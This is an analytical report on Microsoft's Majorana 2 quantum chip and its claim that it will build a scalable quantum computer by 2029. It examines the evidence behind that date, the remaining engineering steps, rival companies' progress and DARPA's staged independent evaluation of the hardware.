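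Frolov objects more broadly that the company's research record is not a solid foundation for the new claims. The 2021 retraction and the disputes over the aluminium devices make it sensible to ask for more data than usual, but the record cannot show whether this measurement is wrong. The lead experiment also includes a stronger control than the earlier injection of quasiparticles in aluminium, because the team controlled when each electron entered and left the wire.

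Jason Zander, who leads Microsoft's quantum team, said Bell Labs did not have to prove that electrons exist before it invented the transistor, whereas Microsoft had to prove that "Majorana and that theory was actually real". Bell Labs could show that a transistor amplified a signal, whatever anyone thought of the theory. Microsoft could similarly settle much of the argument by showing that a tetron passes the test proposed in the company's own roadmap, which uses repeated sequences of X and Z measurements. An ordinary state might still pass at carefully chosen settings, but passing in many devices, with errors that fall exponentially as the wires get longer, would be much harder.

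## From 2033 to 2029: the new target date and DARPA's tests

Even if Microsoft's tetrons turn out to be topological qubits, the company still has to get from one measured wire to a computer that is worth more than it costs to run. It now says it will do this by 2029. The credibility of that date depends on what kind of machine Microsoft means and how much work is left. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is examining both, with access to non-public data.

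### What Microsoft halved

Nayak's statement that Microsoft has cut its timeline in half refers to the time remaining until the target date. On 2 June 2026, the end of 2033 was about 7.6 years away and the end of 2029 about 3.6 years away. If "by 2029" means before that year begins, 2.6 years remained.

News outlets disagree about the old target date. Neowin's *Microsoft unveils Majorana 2 quantum chip, accelerating commercial timeline to 2029* gives 2035, but a move from then to 2029 would cut the remaining time by nearly two thirds. Constellation Research, which reported on the press briefing, gives 2033, which is much closer to a cut of "half".

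Microsoft does not seem to have explained why it chose 2033, but two earlier announcements pointed to the same year. In June 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced its first milestone towards what it called a quantum supercomputer. Krysta Svore, a Microsoft vice-president, said that building one would take less than ten years, meaning before mid-2033, according to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft milestone brings it a bit closer to quantum supercomputer*. In July 2024 DARPA launched a programme to find out whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033, and Microsoft was already taking part in its pilot.

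If Microsoft had estimated the remaining work in detail before and after Majorana 2, and the date had moved from 2033 to 2029, the change would be informative. If 2033 was only a round ten years or DARPA's deadline, the halving compares a loose outer limit with a target, and part of the four-year gain may come from that difference rather than from faster progress.

Between announcing the two targets, Microsoft was vaguer. In February 2025 it promised a fault-tolerant prototype (one that keeps working even when its parts make errors) in "years, not decades". Nayak repeats this phrase in the 2026 post, a few lines before the 2029 target. The prototype still has no date of its own, but Nayak describes it as a step towards a utility-scale machine, so it presumably has to be running well before the end of 2029.

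### What the 2029 machine is supposed to be

Nayak calls the machine "a scalable, practical quantum computer" and adds that it will be a major milestone on the path to "a transformative fault-tolerant quantum computer". Read literally, this means the transformative machine comes later. Constellation Research describes the 2029 target as a utility-scale computer. SiliconANGLE's *With new Majorana 2 quantum chip, Microsoft claims dramatic breakthrough* (2026) calls it both "scalable" and "commercially viable", and Colorado Star's *Microsoft unveils AI-designed quantum chip, eyes 2029 debut* (2026) calls it "commercially useful".

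These words describe different achievements. A scalable computer has a design that its builders can enlarge without starting again, but it could still be too small to be useful. A utility-scale computer must produce results worth more than its cost. Microsoft could therefore finish a modest error-corrected machine in 2029 and say it had met its target, even if customers did not yet have the "commercially useful" computer they had read about.

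Nayak's post gives no number of qubits for 2029, physical or logical. At the briefing he spoke of more than a million qubits on one chip. He must have meant physical qubits, because the chip Microsoft designed to hold a million held eight single tetrons in 2025. Constellation Research presents the million-qubit figure as Microsoft's vision and does not say the company will reach it in 2029.

A million physical qubits would yield far fewer logical qubits. In Sharma and Lau's estimate for breaking RSA-2048, just under a million physical qubits provide 1,450 logical qubits, or roughly one for every 690. Microsoft says its codes need about a tenth as many extra qubits as the previous best approach. That could considerably increase the number of logical qubits, but only if the tetrons' errors are as rare as the codes require.

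The company's earlier definitions are more precise. According to Silicon Republic, the quantum supercomputer that Svore promised in 2023 would perform a million reliable operations per second. Microsoft (2024) wrote that a machine able to solve real problems would make at most one error in a trillion operations. A computer that just met both standards would run for

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{operations}}{10^{6}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

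between errors, on average. Even so, its error rate would be about 100 times too high for breaking RSA-2048 by the figure in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, which is one error in 100 trillion. A machine could thus be valuable to chemists and still unable to break common encryption. Microsoft has not said whether the 2029 computer has to meet its standards from 2023 and 2024.

Nayak said Microsoft would not spread its qubits over multiple chips or refrigerators, whereas many companies plan to link several smaller chips. Using a single chip avoids the difficulty of connecting qubits across separate machines, but nearly everything on that chip has to work at once. If 99% of a million tetrons worked, 10,000 would still be faulty, and the error-correcting code would have to work around them. The tetrons would also have to share one magnetic field, although each could have its own voltages.

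### Did AI or lead shorten the schedule?

Microsoft has explained the new date in two ways. In the blog post, Nayak attributes the halving to rapid progress "enabled by AI". At the briefing, he credited the hardware, saying "the upshot of these new materials and design" was better qubits and a shorter roadmap. Quantum Computing Report attributes the new date to encouraging early tests of the new design.

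AI and lead make more sense as separate reasons for the earlier date. Microsoft began its research on lead before it had AI agents, which weakens the case for reconciling the explanations by saying that AI led to the materials and the materials led to the earlier date. AI and lead would also shorten a project in different ways. Better materials reduce the remaining work, for instance by making a further redesign unnecessary, while agents help the team do the same work faster.

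For agents to halve the schedule on their own, they would have to speed up a large part of the work. If agents make only tuning and measurement 100 times as fast, and $f$ is the share of each development cycle that these used to take, the cycle shrinks by half only when

$$(1-f) + \frac{f}{100} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so } f \approx 0.505$$

To meet the 2029 target, tuning and measurement would have to take just over half of every cycle. If they took a third, the remaining 7.6 years would shrink to about 5.1, and the machine would arrive in mid-2031.

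Lead's effect on the schedule is no easier to calculate. The thousandfold gain is in the Z lifetime, but X errors were the bigger obstacle. If X errors stay near the aluminium tetron's 7% per operation, error correction will not work, however rare Z errors become.

Microsoft does not appear to have published any calculation behind its 2029 target. A useful calculation would state the assumed error rates, the number of physical and logical qubits, how many more chip generations the team needs and how long each will take. Outsiders could then check each assumption as results came in. Microsoft may have an unpublished plan with these details, and DARPA has evaluated some version of it.

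### The steps from one tetron to a useful computer

Microsoft's quantum team published the *Roadmap* in 2025. The paper describes a test for tetrons that uses repeated X and Z measurements. Microsoft's announcement of Majorana 1 describes the steps that follow, each of which needs more working qubits than the one before.

| Step | What the team has to show | What Microsoft has published |
|---|---|---|
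| One tetron | X and Z readings that disturb each other as a qubit's should | Both readings in aluminium, but no rapid sequences of them; only Z in lead |
| Two tetrons | Entanglement, and braiding by measurement | No results |
| Eight tetrons, in a 4×2 array | Error detection on two logical qubits | A chip with eight tetrons, but no results from the array |
| Larger arrays | Error correction that improves as the array grows | No results |

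In the second step, the team has to entangle two qubits, putting them in a joint state that can't be described one qubit at a time. It also has to demonstrate braiding. In theory, when two Majorana zero modes swap places, the qubit changes in a way that depends only on which modes moved around which, so small inaccuracies in the path do no harm. Microsoft plans to produce the same change without moving the modes, by making a series of parity measurements with a second tetron as a helper. This would be a far more demanding test of the physics than a long parity lifetime.

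The third step is error detection, which is easier than correction. A small code can reveal that an error has occurred without identifying it, and the experimenters discard that run. This works only for short calculations. If each step had a one-in-1,000 chance of an error, only about one run in 22,000 would get through 10,000 steps without one. Long calculations need a code that can find and repair errors while the computer runs.

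Microsoft also needs "magic states" for the one kind of operation that lacks topological protection. These are specially prepared qubits that the computer has to make more reliable in some other way, usually by turning many poor ones into a few good ones. The machine must have enough room and time for this work too.

Microsoft presented Majorana 2 about 15 months after Majorana 1. At the same pace, it could finish two more chips and most of a third before the end of 2029. If agents halved the interval, it would have time for five. Some steps can share a chip, as the two-qubit and eight-qubit tests are supposed to, so three generations might be enough if nothing went wrong. But Microsoft did not publicly complete any step between the two chips. It improved the material, which made the first step easier, but it still has to finish that step.

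Outsiders can check Microsoft's progress against a rough timetable that divides the 43 months equally among the four steps and the final machine, allowing just under nine months for each. On that schedule, Microsoft would complete the single-tetron test by about February 2027 and demonstrate braiding by about November 2027. The real stages will differ in length and may overlap, but if the company has not demonstrated braiding by the middle of 2028, the 2029 target will be very hard to believe.

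The last stage is by far the largest. Going from a block of four tetrons to a million means multiplying by 250,000, or doubling about 18 times. Spread evenly over 43 months, that is one doubling every ten weeks. Fabrication could go much faster, because manufacturers can print many copies of a pattern at once, but keeping all the copies working is much harder.

Tuning is a good example. Suppose an agent could tune and measure one tetron in five hours, a hundredth of the three weeks it might take a person. Tuning a million tetrons one at a time would then take about 570 years, and finishing within a week would require tuning about 30,000 at once. The machine would also have to keep correcting the settings as they drift, though small corrections should take far less time than tuning from scratch. The team's radio-frequency method can in principle run on many qubits in parallel, but Microsoft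 would need electronics that can measure thousands of tetrons at once as well as a faster agent.

### IBM's date and its rivals' results

IBM has also set 2029 as its target for a scalable quantum computer, and in May 2026 it announced a $10 billion commitment to quantum hardware, according to Quartz (2026). Constellation Research reported that IBM had also received $1 billion from the US government to expand a quantum chip foundry. Microsoft's old target of 2033 was four years later than IBM's, and Microsoft announced its new one a few weeks after IBM's commitment. This competition gave Microsoft a commercial reason to choose 2029, though that may not be why it chose the date.

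Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, said that all quantum roadmaps "somehow lead to 2030". If companies with very different hardware all choose nearly the same target year, competition and customers' expectations may have influenced the dates as much as engineering.

The companies have set similar target dates, but their published experiments are at different stages. Quantinuum has already measured how a logical qubit improves when it grows from 13 physical qubits to 73. Microsoft has yet to demonstrate error detection with eight qubits, which is one stage earlier. Microsoft argues that its qubits, once they work, will be small and reliable enough to overtake the others. That could happen, but Microsoft has more left to get right in the same three and a half years.

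### DARPA's programmes

DARPA began to examine Microsoft's plan in 2023. According to GeekWire, Microsoft was one of three companies that the agency asked to present design concepts in Underexplored Systems for Utility-Scale Quantum Computing (US2QC), a five-year programme. In February 2024 Microsoft entered the second phase, in which reviewers studied its architecture and engineering plan. A year later, DARPA (2025) announced that it had selected Microsoft and PsiQuantum, a Californian company whose qubits are particles of light, for the final phase.

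By then US2QC had become the pilot for a larger programme, the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative. DARPA says the initiative's final stage has the same technical goals as the last phase of US2QC, which is why the agency now lists Microsoft in that stage. The table is based on the list DARPA published on 8 October 2026.

| Stage | What the company and DARPA do | Maximum award | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
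| A | The company describes a machine with a plausible path to construction | $1 million | Google, Quandela |
| B | It plans the research, the risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| C | The government checks whether the machine can be built as designed and will work as intended | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

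Nayak wrote in June that Microsoft was one of only two companies DARPA had advanced to the final phase. That was true at the time, but DARPA added four more in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*).

DARPA's evaluators include outside specialists from the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. DARPA says more than 50 experts examined Microsoft's and PsiQuantum's approaches, including their components, prototype plans and possible applications, before the final phase. In that phase, the evaluators review the complete design, test hardware and measure how well major prototypes perform. IBM (2026) similarly describes the stage as extensive testing and measurement by independent experts.

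### What a place in the final stage establishes

In 2025 Microsoft called DARPA's selection "validation of our roadmap". The selection is evidence in Microsoft's favour, because a large group of specialists with access to unpublished data spent about two years reviewing the plan and did not find a reason to stop.

But DARPA's experts had assessed a plan, and the final phase is meant to test whether it works. PostQuantum's *PsiQuantum's $125 Million DARPA Deal Buys Verification* (2026) says that PsiQuantum's design has passed the earlier, cheaper reviews and that the government is now paying to test whether it works as drawn. Microsoft is in the same position. DARPA says that several companies, one or none may eventually demonstrate a path to a useful machine.

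The stages also do not rank the companies by their present hardware. Quantinuum is in Stage B despite its experiments with logical qubits, and Google is in Stage A, partly because of when they joined. Google entered in September 2025, more than two years after the government team had started evaluating Microsoft. Companies drop off the list while they wait for their next contract, so a company missing from it has not necessarily failed.

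DARPA selected Microsoft in February 2025, 16 months before Majorana 2, so it based its decision on the aluminium devices, the design and any unpublished work on lead that Microsoft had shown it. The selection was not an endorsement of the 20-second lifetime or the 2029 date, which Microsoft had not yet announced.

Nor does the agency's optimism about 2033 say much about any one company. DARPA estimates that at least one is more likely than not to build an industrially useful quantum computer by then, partly because different technologies face different obstacles. Suppose each of the six companies in Stage C had the same chance $p$ of success and their results were independent. The chance that at least one succeeds would exceed one half when

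$$1-(1-p)^6 > \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so } p > 0.11$$

An 11% chance for each would be enough, or less than 5% each if all 15 companies in the programme are counted. DARPA may well think Microsoft's chances are better than that, but its estimate does not imply it. Micah Stoutimore, who heads the initiative, thinks someone is likely to succeed by 2033 but says it remains "unclear exactly which team or teams" will, according to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Expands Quest to Separate Hype From Reality*.

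Microsoft could miss its own target of 2029 by three years and still meet DARPA's of 2033. If the agency keeps funding the work, that will show that it considers Microsoft's approach worth testing, but not that it expects Microsoft to succeed by 2029.

### The Maryland centre and the tests in late 2026

DARPA had seen Microsoft's devices and data before the autumn of 2026. In June, a Microsoft researcher told reporters that DARPA scientists worked with the quantum team every week and had full access to its data, according to Quartz. The DARPA scientists may therefore know the answers to several of the critics' questions, such as how many lead devices Microsoft has tested and whether any has produced an X measurement.

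Since September the evaluators have also had a place to work with the hardware. Hickman reported in *Microsoft to open new quantum research centre at the University of Marland* that Microsoft had announced a research centre in Maryland a year earlier and said it would house one of the first prototypes of its topological quantum computer. In a post dated 22 September 2026, Charles Tahan of Microsoft's quantum team said the centre was open. It covers 15,000 square feet (about 1,400 square metres) in a building near the University of Maryland that the state had bought and renovated. Microsoft is providing qubits built on the Majorana 2 chip there "for independent testing and evaluation" by DARPA, which is much less than the prototype computer it had said the centre would house.

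The arrangement could address some of the strongest objections to the June results. Evaluators who can operate the hardware can choose the settings, repeat measurements and ask for raw data from runs that Microsoft did not publish. They could also compare several devices, which the technical paper did not do, and try the sequences of X and Z measurements that the team's blueprint calls for.

How independent the tests are will depend on details that neither Microsoft nor DARPA has made public. Microsoft owns the laboratory and supplies the chips. If the company picks its best devices, DARPA can confirm that they work but can't determine how often Microsoft can make one that does. A random sample from a wafer would be much more informative. It would also help if the evaluators used some of their own instruments and analysis programs, because a fault in Microsoft's would otherwise affect both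 sets of results.

By the end of November 2026, DARPA had not announced a verdict. *Microsoft заявила о квантовом прорыве, теперь американские военные проверят* (Савенко, 2026), a Russian news article citing Live Science coverage from 27 November, says that no final results were available. InternetUA's *DARPA перевірить квантову технологію Microsoft* (2026), a Ukrainian report from 28 November, adds that about 50 DARPA engineers are involved, according to a Microsoft representative, and that the evaluation should continue until 2029. Both reports are second-hand, but the figure of 50 matches the number DARPA gave in 2025.

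If the evaluation lasts until 2029, DARPA's final judgement will arrive at about the same time as the machine, too late to help anyone judge the date. Interim results would be more useful, but the public may not see them. DARPA promises to share its findings with "other U.S. government stakeholders" but makes no similar promise to physicists or customers. A large new contract might be the first visible sign of progress. PsiQuantum received one in July 2026, worth $125 million and tied to its performance, ten months after a first Stage C award of $31.8 million.
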